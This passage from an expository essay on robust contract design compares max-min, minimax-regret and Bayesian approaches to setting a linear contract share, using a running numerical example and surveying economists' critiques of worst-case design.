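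But minimax regret is still a worst-case rule, and its worst cases are no more plausible than those of max-min. At a 20% share, the worst case is an agent who has a costless shortcut and also a highly productive project that is just too costly for him to choose. At a 50% share, it is an agent who can produce twice as much as the known action without effort.

To compute regret, the principal must also know an upper limit on what any agent could achieve, whereas she can compute a max-min guarantee from the known action alone. She may have a good idea of the largest possible harvest from a farm. For a new kind of software or a new drug, any upper limit may be a guess, and missed opportunities matter most in these cases.

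Bergemann and colleagues criticise both max-min and minimax regret for depending on extreme cases. In their procurement problem, the max-min rule depends on the seller with the highest possible cost. If the buyer fails to consider a seller with slightly higher costs, the rule can leave her with a guarantee of zero. Many payment rules also tie for the best guarantee. Minimax regret depends instead on the seller with the lowest possible cost.

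The objection to max-min has less force in the running example, because the action the principal knows the agent can take keeps her guarantee from collapsing when she considers more technologies. Bergemann and colleagues accept that max-min can work well in other problems, especially when the uncertainty does not affect how much surplus is available. In the running example, the attainable surplus may be anything from 96 to 200, which is why minimax regret and max-min lead to such different shares.

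A mistake about the bound may not raise the principal's largest regret by much. If she believes that output cannot exceed 150 and offers 28%, but the true limit is 200, her largest regret is about 106 instead of the best possible 100. If she makes the opposite mistake and offers 50% when the limit is 150, her largest regret is 75 instead of 70. Regret changes slowly over this range of shares, while the guarantee falls by more than a quarter between 20% and 50%. A principal who cares about both could reasonably offer 30%, which guarantees her 60.7 and keeps her largest regret to about 105.

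## Using a probability distribution over what the agent can do

Neither max-min nor minimax regret depends on how likely each technology is. For example, a 20% share guarantees the principal 64 whether half of all agents have a costless shortcut that yields 80 or only one in a million does. A Bayesian principal assigns a probability to each possible technology, works out what an agent with each technology would do under each contract, and picks the contract with the highest average payoff.

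With linear contracts, the principal only has to check a few shares. Raising the share slightly costs her money and gains her nothing unless it makes some agent switch to a better action, so the best share is either zero or a share at which some agent switches.

### A possible shortcut and a possible project

Suppose the agent, who can idle or produce 100 at cost 4, might also have a shortcut that yields 50 at no cost, or a project that yields 200 at cost 24. He prefers the known action to the shortcut only if 100α − 4 is at least 50α, which requires a share of 8%. He prefers the project to the known action only if 200α − 24 is at least 100α − 4, which requires 20%. The principal's payoffs are:

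| Share | Known action only | With the shortcut | With the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 96 | 48 | 96 |
| 8% | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | 160 |

If the shortcut exists with probability p and the project is impossible, a 4% share earns her 96 − 48p on average and an 8% share earns 92. She should switch to 8% once p exceeds 1/12.

If instead the project exists with probability q and the shortcut is impossible, a 4% share earns the principal 96 and a 20% share earns her an expected 80 + 80q. The larger share is therefore better when q exceeds 0.2. It is also the max-min share, but the Bayesian principal offers it for the chance of earning 160. If she thinks q is only 10%, she offers 4%.

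The two possibilities interact because a principal who thinks p is above 1/12 would pay 8% anyway, so a 20% share only has to earn her more than 92. If the shortcut and the project are independent, she offers 20% once q exceeds 0.15.

A small error in her probabilities costs her little, because near each cutoff she earns about the same from either share. A large error costs her much more. For example, if she thinks p is 5% when it is really 50%, she offers 4% and earns 72 on average instead of 92.

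She also has no reason to restrict herself to linear contracts. If each action always yields its average output, she can pay 4 for an output of 100, 24 for an output of 200, and nothing otherwise. This earns her 96 from an agent without the project and 176 from an agent with it, which is the whole surplus in both cases.

### Paying for evidence of the intended action

Output is usually random, and then the classical theory recommends paying for the results that are the best evidence that the agent did what the principal wanted. Suppose she wants him to work, which costs him c more than shirking. Some output occurs with probability g if he works and f if he shirks. If she pays an amount b for that output and nothing for any other, he works as long as b(g − f) is at least c. Setting the two equal gives her expected payment:

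expected pay = cg/(g − f) = cr/(r − 1), where r = g/f

The number r is the likelihood ratio. The higher it is, the closer the expected payment comes to c, the least the principal could pay. With two actions and limited liability, she should therefore pay only for the output with the highest ratio.

This is why the marketing director's best contract paid 3 for a post worth 7 and nothing for a post worth 1. A careful video is 5/3 times as likely as a quick clip to be worth 7, and only a third as likely to be worth 1. The video costs the influencer 1 more than the clip, so the formula gives an expected payment of 2.5, which is the payment of 3 times the video's 5/6 chance of being worth 7.

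If the agent dislikes risk, the principal should spread the pay over more outputs. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the condition that the best contract w must satisfy at every output y:

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ(1 − f(y)/g(y))

Here u is the agent's utility from money, λ reflects what he needs to accept the contract, and μ reflects how hard it is to get him to work. A higher likelihood ratio raises the right-hand side, so his marginal utility must be lower and his pay higher. Compared with a fixed wage, he gets a bonus for outputs that suggest he worked and a penalty for outputs that suggest he shirked. Holmström finds this surprising because the principal in the model already knows that the agent will work, yet her best contract sets his pay as if she were inferring his effort from the output.

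His insurance example shows which information the rule leaves out. If locking the door makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss is no evidence of whether the customer locked it. The customer should therefore pay a fixed deductible after a break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss, however large.

Pay can even fall as output rises. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the best contract pays 3.93 for an output of 5, 2.04 for an output of 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. Only one action can yield 5.2, and the principal doesn't want the agent to take it, because it produces 0.1 more output on average than the action she prefers but costs the agent 0.2 more. A salesperson on such a contract would have a reason to hide or cancel orders.

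The principal also needs accurate probabilities. Suppose the careful video is worth 7 with probability 4/5 instead of 5/6. At 3 per successful post, the influencer now nets 0.4 from the video and still nets 0.5 from the quick clip, so he makes the clip. The director earns 2.5 instead of 3.5.

She can protect herself against small mistakes of this kind. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, consider an agent who might take any action that leaves him within δ of his best payoff. If output and costs are scaled between 0 and 1, the principal can limit her loss to 2√δ − δ by shifting his pay towards a share of her output. If δ is 0.01, she loses at most 0.19, but this guarantee covers only actions on her list.

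### A bonus that suits the prior

The principal who thinks the agent may have a shortcut that always yields 50 could offer a bonus of 4.10 for an output of exactly 100. If the known action always yields 100, it leaves the agent 0.10, while the shortcut pays him nothing, so he takes the known action whether or not he has the shortcut. She then earns 95.90 whatever p is, which under her prior beats the 92 she earns with the 8% share.

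Suppose the agent has a costless action the principal did not list, which yields 100 one time in forty and nothing otherwise. It pays him just over 0.10 on average, so he takes it, and she earns about 2.40 on average. The bonus guarantees her only about 2.34, compared with 64 for a 20% share.

A more ordinary mistake can also hurt her. If the shortcut exists, costs nothing and averages 50, as she thought, but yields 100 half the time and nothing the other half, the bonus pays the agent 2.05 on average for taking it. He takes it and she earns 47.95, whereas the 8% share would still earn her 92. To use the bonus safely, she needs a prior over entire output distributions, while for a linear contract she only needs one over averages and costs.

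Holmström mentions that strong sales incentives at Wells Fargo led some managers to sell phony accounts, a response the bank had overlooked. A prior over how hard the managers would work at selling real accounts would not have helped, because it would not have included selling phony ones.

### Bayesian arguments for a constant share

Carroll's argument for linear contracts relies on the worst case, but economists have also derived them from models in which the principal has a single probability distribution. In two of these models, the agent can respond to the contract in many ways, and the principal knows this.

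In *Managerial Incentives* (1995; journal version 1998), Diamond studies a manager who can change the distribution of profit through any gamble or insurance that leaves average profit unchanged. He proves that if the manager can do this whether or not he works, a linear contract costs the principal no more than any other contract that gets the manager to work.

The running example shows why. Suppose the agent certainly has the shortcut that yields 50, and can gamble the proceeds. If the principal offers a bonus for an output of 100, the agent can take the shortcut and bet the 50 on a fair coin toss, which gives him an even chance of the bonus for no effort. To make him prefer the known action, the bonus must be at least 8, the same as he would get from an 8% share. A bonus for an output of 200 would have to be 16, and since an agent who takes the known action could reach 200 half the time,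 the principal would again pay 8 on average.

Diamond also considers a manager who can choose between strategies only after making an effort. A contract based on likelihood ratios reduces the cost of motivating effort, but it encourages the manager to choose strategies that raise his pay at the expense of profit. In a large firm, profits may run to billions while a few million is enough to motivate the manager, so distorted choices matter far more than savings on his pay. As the cost of effort shrinks relative to profit, the best contract approaches a constant share. This result requires that the manager can shift probability between all possible outcomes. If he has fewer ways to respond than the principal has payments to set, several contracts lead to the same strategy, and the principal's best choice among them again depends on likelihood ratios.

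Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, derive linear pay from a model in which the agent acts over many periods and his attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much he has already earned. The best contract counts how often each kind of observable event occurs and pays a fixed rate for each. They attribute this partly to the agent's many options, which let him exploit a more complicated contract. For example, a sales representative with a monthly target can relax once he has met it, or delay orders until next month if he is sure to miss it. A constant commission gives him no reason to do either.

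These results are about exact optimality under special assumptions. Computer scientists have instead asked how much the principal can lose by using a linear contract when another would be better.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows that if the principal knows the technology, the best linear contract earns her at least 1/n of what the optimal contract does, where n is the number of actions. The proof starts with the actions the agent would take at different shares, in order of output. Let R be an action's average output and W its surplus.

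1. The agent moves from action i − 1 to action i at the share where his part of the extra output just covers the extra cost.
2. At that share, the principal's part of the extra output equals the extra surplus, Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁. She also keeps part of the output he was already producing, so she earns at least this much in total.
3. The increases in surplus over all the steps add up to the whole surplus, so one of at most n steps must provide at least 1/n of it.

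The bound is tight. Suppose the agent can produce 1 at no cost, 10 at cost 8.1 or 100 at cost 97.2. He switches to the second action when his share of output reaches 90% and to the third when it reaches 99%. The principal keeps 1 at each of these shares, the same as if she paid nothing. If she instead pays 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise, she keeps 2.8. With n actions of this kind, spacing the outputs and costs further apart brings the ratio as close to n as you like.

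Few real jobs look like this. The ratio also grows no faster than the logarithm of the range of average outputs, or of the range of costs, so a linear contract does very badly only when there are many actions and both ranges are enormous. Limiting the number of possible output levels doesn't bound the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with only three.

Uncertainty about the agent can make linear contracts look better. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who knows what each action produces and how much effort it takes, but has only a prior over the agent's cost per unit of effort. An agent with a 50% share of the output and a unit cost of 3 chooses the same action as one with a unit cost of 6 who keeps all the output. Surplus is output minus the cost of effort, so the principal's half of the output is worth at least half the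 surplus the second agent would create. So with a 50% share, she earns on average at least half the total surplus there would be if everyone's costs doubled.

Suppose the possible costs start at zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones. Doubling all the costs then removes at most half the surplus, so the 50% share earns the principal at least a quarter of the surplus, however many actions there are. If the lowest cost is above zero, Alon and colleagues also require that agents with up to three times the lowest cost contribute no more than a third of the surplus. Some linear contract then earns at least a ninth of the surplus. They advise against taking these constants too literally, and their benchmark is the full surplus, which even the best contract may not reach.

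The condition rules out priors in which little of the uncertainty matters to the principal. For example, an agent's unit cost might be anywhere from 1 to 100, but only agents with costs very close to 1 are worth hiring. The principal's problem is then almost the same as if the cost were known, and a linear contract can again do worse than the optimal contract by a factor that grows with the number of actions.

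In Alon and colleagues' model, the principal knows what the agent can do but is unsure how costly effort is. In Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), *Bayesian Agency*, agents can differ in both their costs and their output probabilities, which is closer to not knowing what actions they have. The best linear contract can then fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of agent types, even if each type has only two actions, but only when the amounts at stake are tiny compared with the largest possible output. The optimal contract is also hard to find. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a shortfall factor that grows more slowly than the number of types, so in the worst case a principal facing many types can't efficiently find a contract that does much better than a linear one. If the number of types or of output levels is fixed, she can find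 the optimal contract efficiently.

Linear contracts are sometimes close to the Bayesian optimum, but less reliably than they are optimal in the worst case. Zhang (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Principal Agent Problems and Optimality of Contracts*, attributes part of this difference to averaging. The minimum of several single-peaked functions is also single-peaked, but their average may have several peaks. A Bayesian principal who averages over different agents can therefore face a more irregular problem than one who considers only the worst agent.

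### Where the probabilities could come from

The principal could ask the agents what they can do, but they may not answer honestly. Before he became an economist, Holmström collected data at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, for a planning model it would use to allocate investment. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get their plants enough money. Holmström concluded that the project was misguided and suggested abandoning it.

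Records of past agents are harder to manipulate, but what they contain depends on the contracts those agents had. Suppose a firm has always paid 4%. Agents with the shortcut will have used it, so the firm can estimate p from how often output was 50. It can't estimate q, because no agent takes the project for less than 20%. If the firm has always paid 8%, no agent will have used the shortcut or taken the project, so every agent in its records looks as though he has only the known action.

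The firm could run a trial in which it offers agents a 20% share. Each agent without the project would cost the firm 16 more than if it had offered 4%. If q were 0.2, the chance that 14 agents in a row would lack the project would be about 4%. So after 14 such agents, at a total cost of 224, the firm would have fairly good evidence that a 20% share isn't worth paying.

Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, works out how large a trial has to be in general. A music platform, for example, might test royalty rates on a sample of musicians before changing the rate for everyone. It doesn't know the distribution of musicians' abilities and costs, but it can work out what each rate would have earned from the sample, and it picks the rate with the highest average. To come within ε of the best possible rate with probability 1 − δ, it needs a sample proportional to:

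ln(1/δ)/ε²

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many musicians. Up to a constant factor, comparing every rate takes no more musicians than testing a single one, however many actions each musician has, because a musician never produces less at a higher rate and so a limited set of rates can represent all the others.

The constant in Høgsgaard's theorem is large enough to matter in practice. With earnings scaled between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 3 million musicians, although he did not try to make this number small. A standard statistical bound requires only 185 to estimate the earnings from a single rate that accurately. The platform must also be able to work out how each sampled musician would respond to every rate, and most firms don't know that much about their past employees.

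### Learning from one agent after another

A principal who hires many agents in turn can adjust the contract as she goes, seeing only the output each agent produces. Computer scientists judge such a method by its regret, which they define differently from Savage. Their regret is how much less the principal earns over all the rounds than if she had always offered the contract that earns the most on average across the population of agents.

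Dütting and colleagues report bounds that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023. With linear contracts and S rounds, the principal can keep her total regret to about S^(2/3), and no method can do better in general. Her average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If she considers every contract and there are ten levels of output, the same reduction can take about a trillion times as many.

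Linear contracts are easier to learn because the principal knows which way to err. If every agent has the shortcut, the best share is 8%. Offering 9% lowers her payoff from 92 to 91, while offering 7% makes the agent take the shortcut and lowers it to 46.5. She can therefore aim slightly high. Other contracts also have a safe direction in which to change the payments, but it varies from one contract to another.

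Bacchiocchi and colleagues achieve similar rates for general contracts when agents respond only approximately to their incentives. The principal starts without knowing the agents' costs or output probabilities, and she doesn't need to know in advance how much each outcome is worth to her.

To see how this regret differs from Savage's, suppose 30% of agents have the project and none has the shortcut. The best fixed share is 20%, which earns the principal 104 on average. Once she has learned to offer it, her regret in the computer scientists' sense stops growing. But if she knew each agent's technology before choosing his share, she would offer 4% to those without the project and earn 115.2 on average. At 20%, her regret in Savage's sense is still 16 for each agent without the project, however many agents she has already hired.

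Savage's regret also requires no population of agents, since it applies to a principal who hires one agent once. The learning bounds assume that every agent comes from the same distribution, so if new software gives agents a shortcut their predecessors lacked, the principal can't use earlier hires to estimate how common it is. She has to judge for herself whether p is above 1/12, or wait for the first outputs of 50.

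## The charge that worst-case design is too pessimistic

A principal who offers a 20% share instead of 4% earns 80 instead of 96 if the agent has no unknown actions. Critics of max-min say she pays 16 to insure against agents who rarely exist. They also object to where the worst case comes from and how people who follow the rule behave.

### What the insurance costs

Lars Svensson objects to worst-case design in monetary policy, where it is called robust control. In a passage quoted in Barlevy's *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), he warns that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome". Barlevy replies that a policymaker without probabilities cannot call any model unlikely. He adds that a policy designed for the worst case usually does well in similar cases too, because payoffs tend to change smoothly.

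The reply about probabilities proves too much. A principal may be unable to say whether 2% or 5% of agents have a shortcut and still be sure that most do not. She can also work out what the insurance costs under priors she finds reasonable. Suppose every agent has a costless shortcut whose output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With a share α of at least 4%, he takes it only if it yields more than 100 − 4/α, and her average payoff is:

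(1 − α) × (100 − 0.08/α²)

| Share | No agent has a shortcut | Every agent has one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 96 | 48 |
| 8% | 92 | 80.5 |
| 11.5% | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| 20% | 80 | 78.4 |

Even if every agent has a shortcut, 20% is too high, and the principal's best share to offer is about 11.5%. But offering 20% rather than 11.5% costs her less than 5, while offering 4% costs her 35. If only some agents have a shortcut, 20% beats 4% when they are more than about 34% of all agents, but it never beats 8%. A Bayesian principal would need a different reason to offer 20%, such as a good chance that the agent has a valuable project that a smaller share would not cover.

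Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, tested this kind of insurance on four models used at the European Central Bank. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss performed only moderately worse on average, though the priors that would justify it strongly favour one model. Svensson's objection is therefore a good reason for a principal with some idea of the probabilities to offer less than 20%, but not to go back to 4% unless she is fairly sure that shortcuts are rare.

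### Whether anyone decides this way

Few managers have ever calculated a worst case over all possible technologies. Carroll does not consider this a serious objection, because few have a complete prior and maximise expected utility either. Real decision-makers are somewhere in between, which is hard to model, and he thinks both extremes can provide useful insights.

This seems right for a model with one principal, but it is less convincing when several parties each guard against their own worst case. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is certain what the others will do. Each must therefore be unsure about the environment but certain that the others are unsure in the same way. Carroll admits that this is hard to believe.

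How managers usually choose is also weak evidence of how they should. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that a belief needs reasons behind it, and applies this to a health official deciding whether to give babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. She would struggle to justify to bereaved parents a decision based on an arbitrary prior. She could instead follow an established default or plan for the worst case, but the paper concedes that neither is perfectly rational, because defaults favor the status quo and worst-case choice violates the sure-thing principle.

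### How wide to make the ambiguity set

A worst case depends on which possibilities are considered, and some problems specify them completely. Barlevy describes a hiker in a dense forest who knows that he is exactly one mile from a straight road but not in which direction it lies, so he has to consider every direction and nothing else. If he walks a mile and then follows a circle around his starting point, he may have to walk as far as 7.28 miles. The route with the best worst case never takes more than about 6.40 miles.

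A central bank has no such natural list. Economists usually start with a benchmark model and include every model within some distance of it, and they choose both the benchmark and the distance. The principal has to make a similar choice. Suppose she is sure that no unknown action has an expected output above some limit. The best linear contract then depends on that limit:

| Limit on unknown actions | Max-min share | Guarantee |
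| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 96 |
| 50 | 8% | 92 |
| 80 | 20% | 80 |
| 88 | 33% | 67 |
| None | 20% | 64 |

As the limit rises, she first pays the agent more to keep him from taking a shortcut. Above about 89, this becomes too expensive, so she goes back to 20% and accepts that he may take a very productive shortcut.

A principal who sets the limit at 50 in effect gives every more productive action a probability of zero, which is a strong belief for someone who says she has no prior. If she rules out almost nothing, she may have no guarantee at all, for example if the agent might enjoy an unknown action so much that he would do it for almost no pay.

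Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose using data to help decide which models to guard against. Their method uses detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would confuse two models. The policymaker need not guard against a model that the available data would easily show to be wrong.

The principal could do something similar. Suppose she is worried only about a costless shortcut that yields 10, and is choosing between a 4% and a 10% share. As calculated earlier, she should offer 10% if the shortcut's probability might be above 6.9%. If none of the agents she has hired at 4% took the shortcut, she can rule out any probability that would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. After 40 agents, the highest probability left is 7.2%, so she offers 10%. After 50, it is 5.8%, so she offers 4%.

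The one-in-twenty standard is still her choice, but other people can see and argue about it. The objection is harder to answer when she has no records, because nobody can check where she set the cutoff.

### Guarantees that collapse at the edge of the set

A principal who slightly underestimates what unknown actions can yield may lose a lot of money. For example, a principal who is sure that no unknown action yields more than 50 offers the agent 8% and counts on earning at least 92. If the agent has a costless shortcut that yields 51, he takes it, because it earns him 4.08 and the known action leaves him only 4 after costs. The principal then earns 46.9.

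*Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) finds that several published worst-case solutions can perform much worse when the designer's assumptions are slightly wrong. In its simplest example, a seller with one item assumes only that the median of the buyer's possible valuations is 100. If she charges 100, she sells at least half the time, so she is guaranteed 50 on average, and no other selling rule guarantees as much. But if the buyer is certain to value the item at 99.99, she sells nothing, even though she was wrong about the median by only 0.01.

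Minimax-regret rules can fail in the same way. Ball and Kattwinkel illustrate this with Guo and Shmaya's problem, in which a division proposes one project and headquarters decides whether to approve it. Suppose every project is worth between 0.5 and 1 to the division and between 0 and 1 to headquarters. The best rule keeps regret to at most a third. It always approves projects worth at least two-thirds to headquarters, and approves any other project with just enough probability to give the division an expected payoff of 0.5.

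Suppose the division has two projects. The first is worth 0.5 to the division and 1 to headquarters, and the second is worth 1 to the division and nothing to headquarters. The division expects 0.5 from proposing either, so it is willing to propose the first, which headquarters prefers. If the first is worth only 0.49 to the division, it proposes the second and regret jumps to 1.

Ball and Kattwinkel address the problem by requiring a guarantee to hold approximately for priors just outside the ambiguity set as well. A prior counts as close if it differs from one in the set only by small changes in the probabilities or in the states themselves, such as a valuation of 99.99 instead of 100. Making the set slightly larger is not enough, because the guarantee can still fail just outside the larger set. Whether it does depends on the kind of information that defines the set.

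If the seller knows the mean valuation instead of the median, every guarantee passes the test. Suppose she thinks the mean is 100 but the buyer certainly values the item at 99. Moving 1% of the probability to a valuation of 199 brings the mean back to 100, and such a small change has little effect on her average payoff. To bring the median back to 100, she would have to move half the probability.

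Ball and Kattwinkel show that sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, are also safe. Sets defined by quantiles or by which states are possible are not. A single prior isn't safe either, so Bayesians have the same problem. In an example of Carroll's, a seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to value an item at 1, 2 or 3. She charges 2 and expects to earn 4/3. If the middle valuation is actually just below 2, she earns only 2/3 on average.

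In the running example, the max-min contract gives the agent a 20% share, and its guarantee changes little if the principal makes a small mistake about the known action. The contract still guarantees her 63.2 if the action yields 99 instead of 100, and 60 if it costs 5 instead of 4. Under a 4% share, either mistake would leave an agent with no other actions idle, and the principal would earn nothing. Ball and Kattwinkel's objection is therefore a reason to be careful with narrow ambiguity sets, but not a reason to prefer the Bayesian contract to Carroll's.

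### Changing plans and refusing information

People who apply max-min to a set of priors may also make plans they know they will not carry out. Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone who ranks bets by their lowest expected winnings can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", for a $100 prize.

1. With no further information, the lowest expected winnings are $33.33 for red or yellow and $66.67 for black or yellow, so she prefers black or yellow.
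2. Before she bets, a friend offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win.
3. If it is not yellow, the chance that it is red is somewhere between one third and one, while the chance that it is black is between zero and two thirds. She would now rather bet on red or yellow.
4. If she accepts the offer, she will therefore bet on red or yellow whenever the choice matters, which she currently values at $33.33. If she declines, she can make the bet she values at $66.67.

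She turns down the free information and would pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing it. An employer could be in the same position if the colors were types of agent, the bets were contracts and the information came from an aptitude test.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009) that most economists would consider such behavior absurd, and that this counts against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. A decision maker could avoid it by sticking to her original plan, but then costs she has already paid can affect her choices.

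Suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, she can win $100 by guessing whether it is red or black. Beforehand, she can pay $10 for an extra $100 prize that she wins if the ball is yellow. Her best plan is to guess black if she buys the extra prize and red if she does not. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she can no longer win the extra prize or recover the $10, but if she sticks to her plan, her guess still depends on whether she paid.

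*Economics and Philosophy* published their paper in a 2009 special issue with several replies. In one reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi denies that the person in such examples dislikes information, because accepting it also means giving up the ability to commit to a plan. If the person could still commit, the information could never hurt her, since she could always choose to ignore it.

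Siniscalchi thinks a theory of choice can have any two of the following features, but not all three: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it makes choices depend only on what can still happen, and it ensures that people carry out their plans. He considers which two to keep a matter of taste, although he shares some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's unease about letting past costs matter.

Siniscalchi explains why the decision-maker refuses the information, but refusing can still leave her worse off. A Bayesian with a single prior never has to choose between information and commitment. An employer can often solve the problem easily by deciding before the test which contract will follow each result and writing this into company policy.

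Carroll's principal has no reason to refuse information about the technology, because a test that rules out some technologies can raise her guarantee but never lower it. However, she ignores evidence that makes a technology less likely without ruling it out. If she starts with every possible prior and updates each one, she still has every possible prior afterwards, so even a thousand good references would not change her 20% offer. The objection about refusing information therefore applies mainly to principals with a narrower set of priors, who can also learn from references.

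### Sims's criticism of robust control

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the macroeconomist Christopher Sims criticised worst-case methods in monetary policy. He saw no reason to recommend that policymakers violate the sure-thing principle. A person who applies max-min afresh to each set of choices can accept a Dutch book, a collection of bets certain to lose money. Sims accepted worst-case rules as shortcuts, but thought that a central bank should have stricter standards for shortcuts than someone buying a washing machine.

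Sims suggested finding a prior that would make the worst-case policy optimal and asking whether that prior is believable. A principal has a Bayesian reason to prefer a 20% share to other linear contracts if she expects more than one agent in five to have the project that yields 200 at cost 24, and none to have a shortcut. If every prior that supports the share seems absurd to her, Sims would advise her to discard the share.

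Barlevy replies that some Dutch books also work against people who maximise expected utility, so rejecting max-min on this ground is partly a matter of taste. He also points out that Sims's test cannot always be applied. In the lost-hiker problem, for example, no probability distribution over the direction of the road makes the worst-case route the shortest on average.

Thomas Sargent, who developed robust control in macroeconomics with Lars Hansen, responded in an interview excerpted in himaginary's blog post *ロバスト制御理論とカリブレーション* (2012). He said one inspiration for their work was Sims's own early research on approximation errors, which "had a min-max flavor". This suggests that worst-case reasoning can be useful even to a committed Bayesian, as Sims had largely granted.

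Neither reply answers Sims's other complaint, that researchers study minor uncertainties carefully and make dogmatic assumptions about major ones. The papers he criticised allowed for errors in a model's coefficients but left out the danger of a deflationary spiral that the central bank could not stop. He worried that calling the resulting policies robust would distract from the larger risks.

This complaint applies to contracts too, since Carroll's model leaves out theft. If theft is the principal's main worry, a guarantee of 64 that holds only without theft is of little use to her. A Bayesian can make the same mistake by leaving theft out of her prior, so the remedy is a better list of possibilities, whichever rule she uses.

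### Hard cases as a guide to simple designs

Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defend worst-case design on the grounds that the environments where it is hardest for a designer to do well tend to lead her to simple rules that also work in other environments. They do not claim that the worst case is likely.

They begin with a story about the economist Roger Myerson, who in the late 1970s had $100 of computer time for studying auctions. He tried three small examples at 25 cents each. In two of them the buyers' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if she had known the values. In the third, the values were independent and she earned less. Myerson built his theory on the independent case. The theory led to familiar auctions with a reserve price, which work reasonably well in many other settings.

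The correlated case leads to much stranger auctions. In Carroll's example, two bidders have values between 0 and 1, which are identical half the time and independent otherwise. The seller charges the winner his full bid. She also makes each bidder accept a side bet that pays him 1 if the two bids match and charges him 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on the side bet on average, while a dishonest one is almost certain to lose it. Both therefore bid honestly, and the seller gets the whole surplus. But if the values match only 40% of the time, an honest bidder loses 0.2 on average and stays out of the auction.

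Brooks and Du measure how hard an environment is by its potential, the most the designer could earn there under any rules. No set of rules can guarantee more than the potential of the hardest environment. In several important problems, some rules guarantee exactly that much, so they are also the best rules for the hardest environment. One example is an auction for an item that is worth the same to every bidder. Unlike a first-price auction, it guarantees revenue that approaches the item's full expected value as the number of bidders grows, whatever the bidders know about the item.

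Contracts fit the same pattern. A contract that pays the agent a constant share of output is simpler than one tailored to a list of actions, and it still earns the principal something when her list is wrong.

Carroll warns, however, that robustness and simplicity are not necessarily connected. People often make contracts robust by listing every contingency they can think of, as in software licenses. He also suggests that robust models may seem to favor simple rules partly because economists are more likely to publish results they can easily explain.

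Brooks and Du give their own argument against relying only on the worst case. Suppose one set of rules always earns the designer 1, while another earns 2 in every environment except an odd one, where it earns nothing. The first has the better guarantee, but the second may be the better choice. They therefore treat the highest guarantee as a way to find promising designs, and advise designers to check whether the worst case is plausible. If it isn't, the designer can exclude it and recalculate the highest guarantee.

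They also concede that they cannot define simplicity. Their results show that the hardest environments have an orderly mathematical structure, but this may not make the rules easy for participants to follow. Some of the rules also require calibrated random allocations, which a seller may be unable to commit to. And their theory does not yet explain why independent private values, the model behind Myerson's success, should be the hardest case.

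They also concede a problem with their requirement that every participant have a safe option that can never leave him worse off. Suppose two neighbors could share the $1 cost of a streetlight that is almost certainly worth 75 cents to each of them. A neighbor who takes the safe option pays nothing, so the other would have to pay the full dollar, which is more than the light is worth to him. Both may then take the safe option and leave the light unbuilt, even though splitting the cost would almost always have been worthwhile for both.

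The worst-case guarantee can be zero even when both sides know they would gain from trade. In one example, a seller values an item at 0 or 30 with equal probability, and the buyer always values it at 10 more than the seller does. For some patterns of private information, they would hardly ever trade under any rules. The guaranteed gain is therefore zero under every set of rules, so max-min gives no basis for choosing between them. If only the seller knew the value, they could still trade half the time.

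Tilman Börgers made a different criticism in 2017. As Carroll reports it, a designer can sometimes add features to a max-min mechanism that raise her payoff in favorable environments without lowering it in any other. Max-min gives her no reason to add them, because the guarantee stays the same. Brooks and Du discuss his related suggestion that the rules could let participants reveal which environment they are in. They reply that rules with a separate branch for every environment would be far too complicated for people to use as intended. Their reply is a good argument against adding every possible feature, but not against adding one or two.

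Carroll accepts that the criterion does not really select the simpler mechanism in such cases, but thinks it is still useful to know that a simple mechanism achieves the best guarantee. In the running example, the problem can arise only if another contract also guarantees 64, as the bonus of 20 does when the known action always yields 100. The principal then needs another reason to choose between them.

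## Rules that combine a guarantee with a prior

In procurement, several contracts often tie for the best guarantee. Suppose a buyer values q units of a good at 4q − q²/2. The seller's cost per unit, c, may be anything from 1 to 2, and only the seller knows it. The buyer offers a schedule of quantities and payments, and the seller picks from it.

The worst case for her is a seller with a cost of 2. The most she can earn from him is 2, by buying 2 units for 4. At least three schedules guarantee her this amount:

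- **Flat.** She buys 2 units for 4 from every seller, and always earns 2.
- **Efficient.** She buys 4 − c units, the quantity that maximises surplus. A low-cost seller could pretend that his costs are higher, so she has to pay him extra to choose the larger quantity. These payments absorb all the additional surplus, and she again earns exactly 2 from every seller.
- **Floor.** She buys 5 − 2c units if c is below 1.5, and 2 units otherwise. She earns 2 from sellers with costs of 1.5 or more, and up to 2.25 from the others. Because she buys less than the efficient quantity from most sellers, low-cost sellers gain less by pretending.

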